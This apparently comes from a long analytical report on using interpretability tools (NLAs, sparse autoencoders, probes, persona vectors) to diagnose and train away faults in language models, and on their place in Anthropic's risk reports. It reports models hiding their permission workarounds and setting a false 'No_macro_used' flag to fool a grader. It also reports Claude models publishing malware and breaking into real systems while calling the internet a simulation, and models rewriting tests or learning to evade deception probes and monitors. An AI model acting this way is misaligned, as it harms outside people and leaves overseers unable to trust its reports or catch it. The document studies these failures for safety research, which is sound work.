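A huge training set contains examples of almost anything, so a correct prediction about its contents is weak evidence for a diagnosis unless the prediction was specific. Intervening on the model gives better evidence of a cause, though steering can change more than researchers intend. Developers want a fix that works, but a working fix doesn't prove the diagnosis, because retraining can remove a fault for unrelated reasons.

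### English questions answered in Russian

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic or another language to prompts written entirely in English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated this during the audit before the model's release. In one transcript, the user's message mentioned vodka and the model answered in Russian. The word "vodka" probably did not cause the switch, because the NLA descriptions mentioned Russian before the word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed it to "champagne".

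They then counted the languages named in the NLA descriptions for five transcripts in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each case, the descriptions named the right language well before the model used it, and rarely named any other foreign language. The model seemed fixated on the idea that the user was "really" a speaker of that language, based on very slight clues.

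The researchers suspected that faulty training data had taught the model to look for such clues. If someone had translated a Russian prompt into English but left the reply in Russian, a model trained on the pair would do better by guessing the prompt's original language. They later found training data like this.

This was a specific prediction, and a check of the data confirmed it. It is the best evidence in any of these cases that an NLA reading led researchers to a real cause. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't report how many faulty pairs there were, or whether removing them stopped the model from switching languages.

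It is also unclear how much the NLA helped. A short program that compares the language of each prompt with the language of its reply would find the mismatched pairs, and an engineer whose model answers in the wrong language might think of running one. The researchers reasonably argue that the NLA was useful because they had only vague ideas about the cause and would not have known what to ask a more specific tool. They add that a tool asked whether the model thinks the user is Russian might just guess yes, whereas the NLA mentioned Russian without being asked about it.

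In a similar reported case, Opus 4.6 kept writing a wrong answer, such as 48, although its own calculations kept giving 24. Anthropic already suspected that the model had memorised maths problems paired with wrong answers, so the NLA could at most support that suspicion.

### The tool that returned 492

Anthropic's automated audits also showed that Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored surprising output from its software tools. In one test, a user asked it to solve a simple arithmetic problem by running code. The correct answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy.

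The model got the arithmetic right, but a user who asked for the tool's result would have been misled about where the number came from. That could matter a great deal with a less trivial problem. A developer would want to know whether the model was hiding the tool's output on purpose.

The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 while reading the question and later relied on that answer instead of the tool's. They mentioned deception and incorrectness only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the mismatch as it wrote but had not planned to deceive.

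They checked the first part of this story with an attribution graph. The graph showed that features for "ends with 91" were active while the model read the problem, before it called the tool. The model's answer drew on both its own result and the tool's, but more strongly on its own.

The graph is useful support because it uses SAE features and doesn't depend on a language model's description. However, it estimates each feature's effect from gradients, which measure how the output would respond to a very small change in the feature. Researchers could intervene directly by switching off the "ends with 91" features and checking whether the model reports 492. They could also test the diagnosis without access to the internals, by giving the model a problem too hard to solve in its head. If the diagnosis is right, the model should report whatever the tool returns.

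The claim that the model did not plan to deceive has less support. It rests on finding no mention of deception before the answer, and NLAs can miss things, as they did with Opus 4.6's spoken suspicions in the blackmail test. The system prompt may also have affected the result. It told the model that, for security reasons, users could not see the tool's output, though it also asked for accurate reports. Repeating the test without the sentence about hidden output would show whether secrecy played a role.

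### Cover-ups and graders

Both of those faults could be innocent. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used the model's internals to study conduct that looks less innocent, including overly aggressive actions and two cover-ups. In one, the model hid a way round the limits on its permissions, and in the other it hid its access to the correct answer. Anthropic also monitored activations on a large scale across transcripts from reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. NLAs need too much computation for monitoring on that scale, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think SAEs or probes might be practical.

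Some of the features that Anthropic examined were for "transgressive action". Anthropic goes further in the summary of a later system card, for Claude Mythos 5, writing that its interpretability analyses indicate that the model is aware its reckless actions are transgressive while it takes them. But a feature for transgression could also be active just because the transcript describes a transgression. To show that the feature tracks awareness, researchers would need examples in which the model breaks a rule without realising it, and the feature would have to be less active in those examples.

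In a smaller case from Mythos Preview's training, reading the model's internals revealed reasoning that was missing from the transcript. The model had to complete a task without using macros, which are shortcuts that stand for longer pieces of code. It used one anyway and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to "True" at the top of its script. The NLA descriptions included reasoning about a grader and presented the variable as a trick to mislead it, though the model wrote none of this down.

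Anyone who read the script could see both the macro and the false label. The NLA added a motive for the label, which was to fool whatever scored the work. That is plausible, since it is hard to think of an honest reason for the label, but it is only an interpretation of one transcript. Researchers could test it by telling the model that no automatic grader would see the script and checking whether the model still added the label.

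Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did intervene on a related belief, in a toy setting with Opus 4.6. A user asked for a random odd number, while the system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the NLA descriptions did. The researchers edited the descriptions so that even numbers brought a penalty instead. They then ran both versions through the NLA's reconstructor and took the difference between the two activations:

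*v* = average of [*ĥ*(even is penalised) − *ĥ*(even is rewarded)]

The researchers averaged over five descriptions and added a multiple of *v* only at the token that ends the line of code. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when steered with a random direction, and it never stopped giving numbers.

This is stronger evidence than the researchers' similar experiment on a rhyming couplet about a carrot. In that experiment, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and the model began to rhyme with "mouse" or "house", but adding "mouse" to an activation might just make that word more likely. In the reward experiment, they changed only the word for the consequence, so the edit probably altered something the model used to make its choice.

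However, small changes to the prompt altered how often Opus 4.6 chose even numbers, and the researchers could not reproduce the result with the public version of the model. The experiment supports the general idea that an NLA can detect an unspoken belief about reward, but it doesn't establish what Mythos Preview was doing with its false label.

### Real attacks during safety tests

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude had reached real computer systems. It later found a fourth. All happened in exercises where Claude had to break into a fictional target. Claude was told in the prompts that it had no internet access, but a set-up error had left access open.

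Mythos 5 caused the incident that worried Anthropic most. It published malicious software, which 15 outside systems installed, and used a password leaked by one of them to enter a real company's database. Its chain of thought repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. Google DeepMind's team had hoped that interpretability could settle whether a model was scheming or confused in cases like this.

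In its first report, on 30 July, Anthropic accepted that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. In a longer assessment in September, Anthropic withdrew that claim and wrote that it should not have relied only on what Claude said it believed. Most of the evidence for the change came from methods that don't read activations.

| Evidence about Mythos 5 | Result | Reads internals? |
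|---|---|---|
| Its reasoning during the incident | Clearly recognised signs of the real internet in 1% of actions | No |
| Other copies of Mythos 5, shown each tool output separately | Judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems | No |
| Replays with added signs that the internet was real | Remarks that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but attempts to act outside the test stayed at about 45% | No |
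| Replays with a plain statement that the target was on the public internet | None published the software by the original route, but 22% looked for a simulated one | No |
| T-lens, a measure of which words an activation resembles | Signs of doubt at 11.6% of positions where it called the environment simulated, against 8.2% in comparison text | Yes |
| NLA descriptions | Signs that the environment was real in 44 of the 234 actions (19%) where it called the environment simulated | Yes |

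Together, the first four rows suggest that Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence but interpreted it in whatever way let it continue. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning. The replays count as interventions because the researchers changed what the model had read and observed what it did next. They also found that reminding the model which systems were off limits stopped it 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if it had taken three more turns since. The model's tendency to carry on with what it was already doing seems to have been part of the cause.

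The last two rows could show that Mythos 5 had doubts it never wrote down, but the difference in the T-lens results is small. The NLA figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the NLA would describe a convincing simulation as "real". Anthropic calls these results "inconclusive on their own", though weakly suggestive that the model's statements didn't fully reflect its internal state.

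Anthropic also ran NLAs on Mythos 5's answers when researchers paused the transcript to question the model. In 2,430 answers, the model said that its actions were harmless. For 103 of these (4%), the NLAs repeatedly produced descriptions of rationalising, such as "building a justification for continuing". But the model was writing a justification for continuing, so the NLAs may only have described the text.

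One comparison used an unreleased research model that had broken into another company's system. The NLA descriptions consistently mentioned rationalising in 10 of the 210 answers where the model said it would not attack real targets but carried on, and in none of the answers where it accepted that the targets were real and stopped. But an NLA that merely described the text would show the same pattern, because an answer where the model stops contains no argument for carrying on.

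The clearest diagnosis in the September assessment came from replaying edited transcripts, without examining the model's internals. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of the fictional target. The model had acknowledged in its reasoning that the company was real, so the researchers suspected that its behaviour depended on whether it thought it had permission. In replays, it went on to interact with the company's system about 69% of the time. Adding a record that showed the business was years old made almost no difference (67%). A notice forbidding access reduced the rate to 23%, and an explicit message from the operator reduced it to zero. This is good evidence about the cause, and anyone who can run the model on an edited transcript could collect it.

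Written reasoning can still be a poor guide. Anthropic found that one of its monitors would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's talk of a simulation led the monitor to treat the actions as having no real consequences. Failures like this are a good reason to want access to a model's internals, but this one had a simpler remedy. When the researchers removed the chain of thought and left only messages and actions, the monitor flagged about 50%.

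### The British incident

On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a separate incident, in which it had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. AISI (2026) describes the worst run, in which the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. At first, AISI could not say when the model had understood that its actions were real.

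AISI and Anthropic investigated independently and published their findings on the same day in October. For AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*) built simulated copies of the test, then studied the model's actions, written reasoning and answers to questions. Mythos 5 often claimed, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly.

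This closely matches the biased reasoning in Anthropic's September assessment, and Järviniemi and colleagues inferred it from the model's behaviour and words. They cannot tell from these what the model believed as it attacked. But they can still advise other testers to treat such attacks as evidence of misalignment even when the model says it is in a simulation, because that advice doesn't depend on what the model believed.

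### Which diagnoses hold up

| Diagnosis | Prediction confirmed | Intervention on the proposed cause | Fix reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty translations caused the language switching | Yes, in the training data | No | No |
| Opus 4.6 relied on its own answer of 491 | Partly, by an attribution graph | No | No |
| "No_macro_used" was meant to fool a grader | No | Only for a related belief in another model | No |
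| Mythos 5 had unspoken doubts about the simulation | Weakly, by its answers to questions | No | No |
| Opus 4.7 attacked because it assumed permission (no internals used) | Yes | Yes, in edited transcripts | No |

Of the diagnoses that relied on model internals, only the one about language switching clearly meets the standard, and it does so through a prediction. The explanation of the 491 answer nearly meets it. The other two are reasonable hypotheses about motives, which are much harder to check than faulty data because researchers can't find a motive by searching the training data.

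On the five tests, the proposed use is concrete. An engineer has a transcript of a failure and wants to know what to repair. Researchers have seldom tested these diagnoses on failures whose cause they already knew. For instance, the testers knew that the tool the model called would return 492, but not why the model would ignore it. As with SAEs, a better test would be a contest between teams with and without the interpretability tool to trace faulty translations planted in a model's training data.

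That would also provide the missing comparison with simpler methods. In the cybersecurity investigations, most of the explanation came from replays and questions. Anthropic says researchers have more experience interpreting written reasoning and answers to questions, so it trusts these more than its interpretability results. This may change as researchers become familiar with the newer tools.

This work is strongest on production use, since Anthropic has applied these tools to several commercial models, before release and after real incidents. There is less evidence that it has affected decisions. Anthropic had reported before the September assessment that Mythos 5 was aware of its transgressions, but later wrote that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) described new monitoring and security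 measures on 31 August, while the in-depth analysis was still under way, so the finished white-box results cannot have prompted them. The search through Mythos 5's training found no single root cause. The most useful lead, that more training on when to stop reduces biased reasoning, came from comparing differently trained versions of the model.

Interpretability affected how serious Anthropic judged the incidents to be. For both Mythos 5 and the research model, Anthropic listed possible mismatches between the model's words and its internals among its concerns, though it called the evidence weak in each case. METR, an independent evaluator, has agreed to investigate the four incidents with wide access to transcripts and staff, which should give outsiders a second opinion on Anthropic's judgement.

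## Using a model's internals to guide its training

A developer that has diagnosed a fault usually tries to train it away. Interpretability could help by letting the developer use activations to choose training data, change the activations during training, or reward the model according to what a probe detects in them. Google DeepMind's team has pointed out that any such method has to beat simply using better data.

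### Predicting what a dataset will teach

*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, offers a way to tell before training starts whether flawed data is likely to make a model less truthful in general. For example, a model trained further on a set of chemistry answers, some of them wrong, may learn only those wrong answers or, much worse, may start giving false answers more often on every subject.

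A persona vector *v* is a direction in a model's activations that represents a character trait, such as sycophancy (flattering the user) or a tendency to hallucinate (make up facts). *VSPO* (2026), which uses persona vectors in reinforcement learning, explains that researchers get them from contrasting prompts or examples. They subtract one set of activations from the other, as Anthropic did to find its testing direction in Sonnet 4.5, but they first average each set over many answers, one set showing the trait and the other not.

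To screen a dataset, the company computes how far each training answer lies along *v*, which is *h·v* / ‖*v*‖, and subtracts the same measure for the answer the model would have given by itself. For example, if *v* = (3, 4), its length is 5. A training answer with *h* = (4, 3) lies 24/5 = 4.8 along *v*, and the model's own answer with *h* = (1, 1) lies 7/5 = 1.4 along *v*, so the gap is 3.4. A large average gap suggests that training on the data will strengthen the trait. The company can then drop the answers with the largest gaps.

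The method requires somebody to name the trait first. OpenAI's researchers started instead from a fault that nobody had expected. In 2025, Betley and colleagues had found that training GPT-4o, a commercial OpenAI model, to write insecure code also made it malicious in conversations unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) produced the same effect by training models on bad advice about health, law and other subjects. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery.

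To find out why, they trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features and looked for features that had become more active in the misaligned models. They tested 1,000 candidates by steering and kept the ten that most strongly produced misaligned answers in the original GPT-4o. The strongest was a feature they named "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and it is also active on jailbreaks that ask a model to play a role.

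The researchers had picked these features for their power to cause misalignment, so it isn't surprising that adding them did so. It is better evidence that subtracting the toxic persona feature suppressed misalignment in the models that bad data had made misaligned. The researchers' explanation is that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and that bad advice is easiest to predict if a nasty character is giving it. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models and traced them to web pages with recurring stories about villains and domination.

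A similar clue appeared in plain text when OpenAI's reasoning models were trained with rewards for bad answers. Some of the models then wrote about having a "bad boy persona" in their chains of thought.

### An early warning, and an easy cure

The toxic persona feature might help a company notice bad data early. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples in different proportions. Their behavioural test first detected misalignment when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The feature was already clearly more active at 5% bad data.

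That could be an early warning or a false alarm, since the models trained on 5% bad data passed the behavioural test. A later study suggests that the warning may have been real. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful chats. Even with only 5% insecure code, the models gave some misaligned answers when the prompt asked for output as a Python string, a format that resembles the bad data. At 20%, GPT-4o did so 22.3% of the time, though it seemed almost perfectly well behaved without that prompt. The two teams used different mixtures, so this doesn't prove that the feature had detected the same problem. Testers could also have found the problem without an autoencoder, but only if they had thought to try the Python format.

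OpenAI's researchers already knew which feature to watch, so as a harder test they ranked features using only the training data, without prompts designed to bring out misbehaviour. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features ranked in the top 100. A person could read 100 descriptions and might well notice "toxic persona". The researchers admit that this was still a fairly easy case, because the training was brief and the misbehaviour was easy to see.

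The researchers took a model they had trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and reversed most of the damage by training it on only about 120 examples of secure code. Misaligned answers fell to 0.1%, a single ambiguous case. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour did not return fully to normal.

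This cure doesn't use the model's internals, so anyone who suspected bad data could try it. It may also leave some misalignment behind. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful chats. The resulting model passed the standard test but gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time when asked for a Python string, while the original model never did. That rate is small, but a company that relied on the standard test would have missed it.

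### Adding the fault during training

A company may want to keep a dataset despite its side effects. For example, teaching a model new facts can make it hallucinate more. The model can't easily distinguish a true fact it has never seen from an invented one, so it may learn to state things even when its confidence is low.

*Preventative steering* is a way to let a model learn new facts from its training data without also learning to hallucinate. Researchers add the persona vector for hallucination to the model's activations during training, then stop adding it when training ends. Suppose the new data would be easiest to predict if the activations lay 3 units further along the hallucination direction. Ordinary training changes the weights until the model produces that shift itself. If the researchers add the 3 units, training should change the weights less in that way, and the model should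 be roughly as truthful as before once they stop adding them.

*Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, also from the fellowship programme, measured the method's drawbacks. The researchers taught Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, 1,000 facts about events after its training data ended. They compared preventative steering with ordinary steering, which subtracts the direction after training.

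| Version of the model | Hallucination score (0 to 100) | New facts answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | About 20 | About 6% |
| After ordinary training | Higher | 93% |
| Steered after training | About 20 | 37% |
| Steered during training | About 20 | 79% |

Preventative steering did far better than ordinary steering, and it left the model's score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, unchanged. The model lost about 140 of the 1,000 new facts. The researchers call this loss minor, but a company that ran the training to teach those facts might disagree.

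They also tried the method on medical data that doesn't cause bad traits. MMLU scores barely moved, while sycophancy and hallucination fell from their normal levels to about zero. The drop shows that steering can push a trait below its starting level. Because MMLU is a multiple-choice exam, it would not show whether the model had become too reluctant to answer open questions.

Researchers can get much of the same effect with inoculation prompting, in which they describe the bad trait in the prompt during training and leave the description out afterwards. Tan and colleagues, in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts in three experiments on emergent misalignment, and the rate of misaligned answers fell substantially in all of them. Wichers and colleagues, in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), recommend the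 technique over steering because it only requires changing the prompt.

The sentence can later trigger misaligned behavior, though. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously false answers to trivia questions, using a prompt that told it to do so. With the same prompt after training, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions about 22% of the time. The rate was about 12% when GPT-4.1 itself, rather than another model, had written the false answers. In a different experiment, harmless prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" also brought out misalignment. The study did not test preventative steering, which has no sentence to repeat but might leave hidden faults of its own.

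### Probes as a source of reward

Goodfire, which sells interpretability products, uses probes to decide what to reward a model for. In *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, Goodfire's chief scientist compares current training to steering a bus by a fogged-up rear-view mirror. The company's first full example tries to reduce hallucinations in Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model.

Checking facts is expensive. Reinforcement learning needs a score for a huge number of answers, and a model that searches the web for every claim is slow. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro check a limited set of Gemma's claims in this way and trained probes to predict its verdicts. The system then works in four steps:

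1. One probe finds the checkable claims in Gemma's answer.
2. A second probe estimates the probability that each claim is made up.
3. If that probability is above 0.7, the system asks Gemma to keep the claim, retract it or correct it.
4. Two more probes, one for retractions and one for corrections, estimate whether Gemma dealt with the mistake properly.

During training, the reward for each attempt is a product:

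*reward* = probe's estimate × legibility × relevance

The original Gemma reads the text and assigns the last two scores. The three scores are multiplied, so gibberish that happened to score well on the probe would still have a combined score near zero. In an example the researchers selected, Gemma wrote that Babe Ruth had won the World Series 12 times, then interrupted itself and changed the number to seven.

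The finished system produces 58% fewer hallucinations than the original Gemma on questions it had not seen in training. Much of this reduction comes from running the probes while Gemma answers, rather than from the training.

| System | Reduction in hallucinations |
|---|---|
| Trained Gemma, no probes running | 10% |
| Original Gemma, with probes running and its corrections inserted in the answer | About 31% |
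| Trained Gemma, with probes running but its corrections kept separate | 31% |
| Trained Gemma, with corrections inserted, choosing the best of 32 attempts at each | 58% |

A company that trained a model this way and then released it without the probes would get the results in the first row. Inserting corrections helps, partly because Gemma stops building on its earlier mistakes. Even with the full system running, the probes miss 44% of hallucinations, and Gemma fails to deal with 42% of those they catch.

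Prasad and colleagues spent roughly $3,818 on computing rewards with probes for the first 300 steps of training, and estimate that using Gemini would have cost $344,064. They also compared the probes with a cheaper judge, the original Gemma, by using each to pick the best of 256 attempted corrections. The probes' picks succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often. This fits the idea that Gemma's activations contain information about its mistakes that can't be obtained by prompting it.

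Goodfire was testing its own method, and it now sells a platform for designing models with such methods. Gemini both labelled the probes' training data and graded the final answers, so a consistent error by Gemini could have inflated the result, although the researchers checked samples by hand. The trained Gemma made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, against 63.6 before, so it didn't simply say less. Its scores on standard tests hardly changed, apart from a two-point drop on MMLU.

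### The case against training on a detector

Nanda doubted in 2022 that a detector would keep working if a company trained a model against it. If the model learned to evade a probe for lies, the company would have a dishonest model and a useless probe. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (2025) describes this as a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people aim at it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz has called training on interpretability tools "The Most Forbidden Technique".

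The danger is greatest if training can adjust the activations directly. The company might add the probe's score to the loss:

*loss* = task loss + *λ*(*w·h* + *b*)

The quickest way to reduce the second term is to move *h* in the direction of −*w*. In the earlier ethanol example, the probe had *w* = (0.5, −1) and *b* = −0.5, and the false answer, with *h* = (2, −1), scored 1.5. If training shifts the activation to (1.4, 0.2), the score falls to 0 and the probe no longer flags the answer, but the model can still write 95 °C. Goodfire concedes that naive methods fail in this way.

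Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't have this shortcut, as Taufeeque and colleagues show in *The Obfuscation Atlas*. The model writes a whole answer, the answer gets a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely:

*change in weights* ∝ (task reward − *λ* × probe score) × gradient of log *P*(answer)

Here the probe supplies only a number, and the gradient does not pass through it, so training can't directly compute which change in the activations would fool the probe. Goodfire adds another protection by running its reward probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the trained model's text. The trained model can therefore increase its reward only by changing what it writes.

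But models can also evade a probe by changing what they write. Taufeeque and colleagues trained models on programming problems where the models could see the grading test and could cheat by writing the expected result into the code. When the researchers added a penalty from a deception probe, some models kept cheating but made excuses for it, for example by presenting it as good engineering. Others became honest. Honesty was much more likely when the researchers increased both the probe's penalty and a separate penalty for departing from the model's original way of writing. With both penalties high enough, the honest models solved as many problems as models that had never had a reason to cheat.

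A group advised by Nanda ran a similar experiment on Qwen3-4B, another small open model, which could cheat by replacing the function that tested its code. Without a penalty, the model learned to cheat on about 79% of problems. With a penalty from a linear probe, it cheated on none in all three training runs, even though the probe was right only about 80% of the time. A language model acting as judge also gave some protection but harmed the model's programming more, and inoculation prompts worked in some runs and failed in others. This kind of cheating was easy to detect, since a simple text search would also find code that redefines the test function. When the group used monitors to discard suspicious answers instead of penalising them, some runs ended in cheating. The monitors had become less accurate during those runs, which may be a sign that the model was evading them.

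Gupta and Jenner got a worse result in *RL-Obfuscation*. They rewarded models for writing harmful text that a probe failed to flag, and the models learned to do it even though the gradient never passed through the probe. When the researchers ran the same text through the original and trained models, about 30% of the effect remained, so part of the evasion came from changed activations rather than changed wording. Probes that scored single tokens were vulnerable, but those that took the highest score in a passage or learned how much weight to give each token were robust.

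The difference probably comes from how each model could earn its reward. Gemma could retract a claim it doubted, and the programming models could solve the problem. Gupta and Jenner's models had no honest option, because the researchers rewarded the behaviour that the probe was meant to catch. Safety researchers worry most about cases in between, where honesty is possible but difficult, and a convincing lie earns more. Goodfire's result provides little evidence about those cases. Its probes still worked after 360 steps of training, but Prasad and colleagues accept that they might stop working with more.

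A reward taken from a model's internals can also fail when the model isn't evading it. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* reports on a robot-control model whose sparse autoencoder features seemed to correlate with success. Without training the model further, the researchers used these features to choose among its proposed movements. The chosen movements scored much higher on the features, but the robot did not succeed more often.

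### Keeping a detector for the audit

Amodei hopes to use interpretability to check finished models, but a check is less informative if the model has already been trained to pass it. Goodfire suggests using one set of tools for training and another for testing. That works only if the two sets miss different problems, and two probes built from similar examples may well miss the same ones.

Probes can also become inaccurate when they are left out of training. In Taufeeque and colleagues' experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning with no probe penalty lowered the AUROC of general-purpose deception probes on the cheating models from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66, as the models came to treat cheating as acceptable. Adding the penalty did not make the change larger. A new probe trained on examples of the cheating still detected it perfectly, so the models still encoded the information,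 but along a different direction. An auditor would have to recheck old probes after every round of training and would need fresh labelled examples to do it.

### Nothing yet in a released model

No developer appears to have said publicly that it trained a released model with any of these three methods. This is weak evidence that none has, because developers leave most details of training out of their system cards. In May 2026, Anthropic said it aligns Claude by training it on documents that fit its constitution (Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave), good answers to difficult questions, and varied reinforcement-learning tasks. None of these requires reading activations, though Anthropic could have used activations to choose or check the data. An NLA did help find faulty translations in Claude's training data, but it was used there to diagnose one fault, not to select data routinely.

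Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in training its production models, according to Dubiński and colleagues. Of the two ways to keep a model from absorbing a bad trait, it is the only one known to be in commercial use, and it needs no access to the model's internals.

The methods do better on the other tests. Each has a concrete use and has worked on faults that researchers introduced or could measure. The comparison with simpler methods is mixed. The OpenAI team fixed its models with ordinary data, and nobody has shown that preventative steering is worth the extra effort compared with a prompt. The case for using probes as rewards is the strongest, because they were far cheaper than a fact-checker with web search and more accurate than asking Gemma to grade itself. The clearest recorded change of mind came from OpenAI's Wang and colleagues, who became more optimistic about sparse autoencoders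 but were already interpretability researchers.

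## Interpretability as evidence in Anthropic's risk reports

Since October 2025, Anthropic has published a series of risk reports that state how much danger its trained models pose and why. The reports are a good test of the promise that interpretability will support a formal safety argument, because Anthropic has to connect each conclusion to specific evidence.

The reports grew out of a commitment in Anthropic's safety policy. The company promised "an affirmative case" for models above a capability threshold that it had not yet reached in 2025. The case would identify the main risks from misaligned goals and explain how the company had reduced them. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) presented the first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for making such a case. They avoided the term "safety case" because they were describing the level of risk they saw, not arguing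 that it was below some fixed limit.

### From numbered claims to a level of risk

Anthropic divides its argument into numbered claims, so a reader can accept one and reject another. The August 2026 report covers Mythos 5 and a slightly stronger model that Anthropic uses only internally. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, goes through its reasoning claim by claim. Anthropic splits most of the risk into three kinds: misalignment it knows about, unknown severe misalignment that is pervasive (it would appear across a broad range of inputs), and unknown severe misalignment that depends on a narrow context. For each kind:

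*risk* = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that nobody prevents

Mowshowitz accepts this as true by definition but doubts that it helps much, since nobody knows how to measure the terms. Anthropic's claims describe them with words such as "unlikely" and "low" rather than numbers.

| Claim | In brief | Role in the argument |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Supports many of the others |
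| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Harm |
| 3 | Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Probability |
| 4 | Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is low | Probability and harm |
| 5 | Anthropic would probably prevent catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Share not prevented |
| 6 | It is somewhat likely to prevent such harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | Share not prevented |
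| 7 | Anthropic has considered enough routes to harm | Completeness |
| 8 | Risk from misalignment that someone engineers deliberately is low | A separate risk |

Covert capabilities are abilities to undermine the oversight that Anthropic relies on, for example by planning something harmful without writing the plan down. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic concedes that many of the other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false. That makes Claim 1 an obvious claim to test with interpretability. A model that is good at hiding things could also hide that skill, as the model in the ethanol example hid its knowledge of chemistry, and more behavioural tests might not expose it.

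Interpretability also appears in the report's definition of misalignment. A computation inside a model counts as misaligned if it could affect the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would object. Anthropic suggests that this understanding might come from "powerful interpretability tools that may not currently exist". Without such tools, Anthropic has to infer most of what it wants to know from the model's behaviour.

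### The 2025 pilot

In the pilot, Anthropic (2025) concluded that Claude Opus 4 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning misaligned actions by the model itself that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic's three main claims were that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work, that it could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on such tasks, and that it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across interactions.

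The evidence for the first two claims came from the model's outputs and written reasoning, and from Anthropic's experience with similar models. In one test, SHADE-Arena, a model has to complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. When Opus 4 reasoned in writing, it could not avoid mentioning the side task. For the third claim, Anthropic cited an audit of the model's alignment, trials with model organisms, and what happened after earlier releases. None of the report's headings mentions interpretability.

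In defending the first claim, Anthropic mentions evidence from model internals once, saying it would hope to use more of it if it had not already deployed similar models. Such evidence therefore had little or no part in the pilot's case, because Anthropic thought it could do without it. Anthropic expected this to change, warning that models in the relatively near future might be able to deliberately subvert many of its assessments.

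Anthropic also asked, for each claim, whether deception by Opus 4 could have distorted the evidence. To distort the evidence for the second claim, the model would have had to work out, without writing any of it down, that it was being tested and that it should reason aloud about the task. Anthropic thought the model was unlikely to do this reliably. But the company disclosed that training had probably discouraged Opus 4 from revealing harmful information in its written reasoning. White-box tools could have helped here, since researchers can use them to look for a suspicion of being tested that the model never wrote down.

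Anthropic's internal reviewers and METR both endorsed the pilot's conclusion about the level of risk, though Bowman and colleagues report that both had doubts about parts of the argument and evidence. The reviews also contributed to changes in training intended to make Claude's written reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor. That is a benefit of writing a risk report, not of interpretability.

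### Opus 4.6 and METR's first objection

In February 2026, Anthropic organized its case for Claude Opus 4.6 differently, around three claims. The first is about what to expect given earlier models, the second is about what the alignment assessment found, and the third is that the model could not undermine that assessment. Anthropic's pre-release assessment of Opus 4.6 had included steering experiments to suppress the model's awareness of being tested, so interpretability contributed at least indirectly to the second claim. In a company-wide risk report from the same month, Anthropic gave interpretability its own heading, "Exploratory interpretability", among the evidence for the third claim.

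METR read an unredacted version of the Opus 4.6 report and agreed, in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), that the risk was very low but not negligible. It mainly disagreed about how sensitive the alignment assessment was, because Opus 4.6 might have behaved well only when it recognised a test. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. It said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

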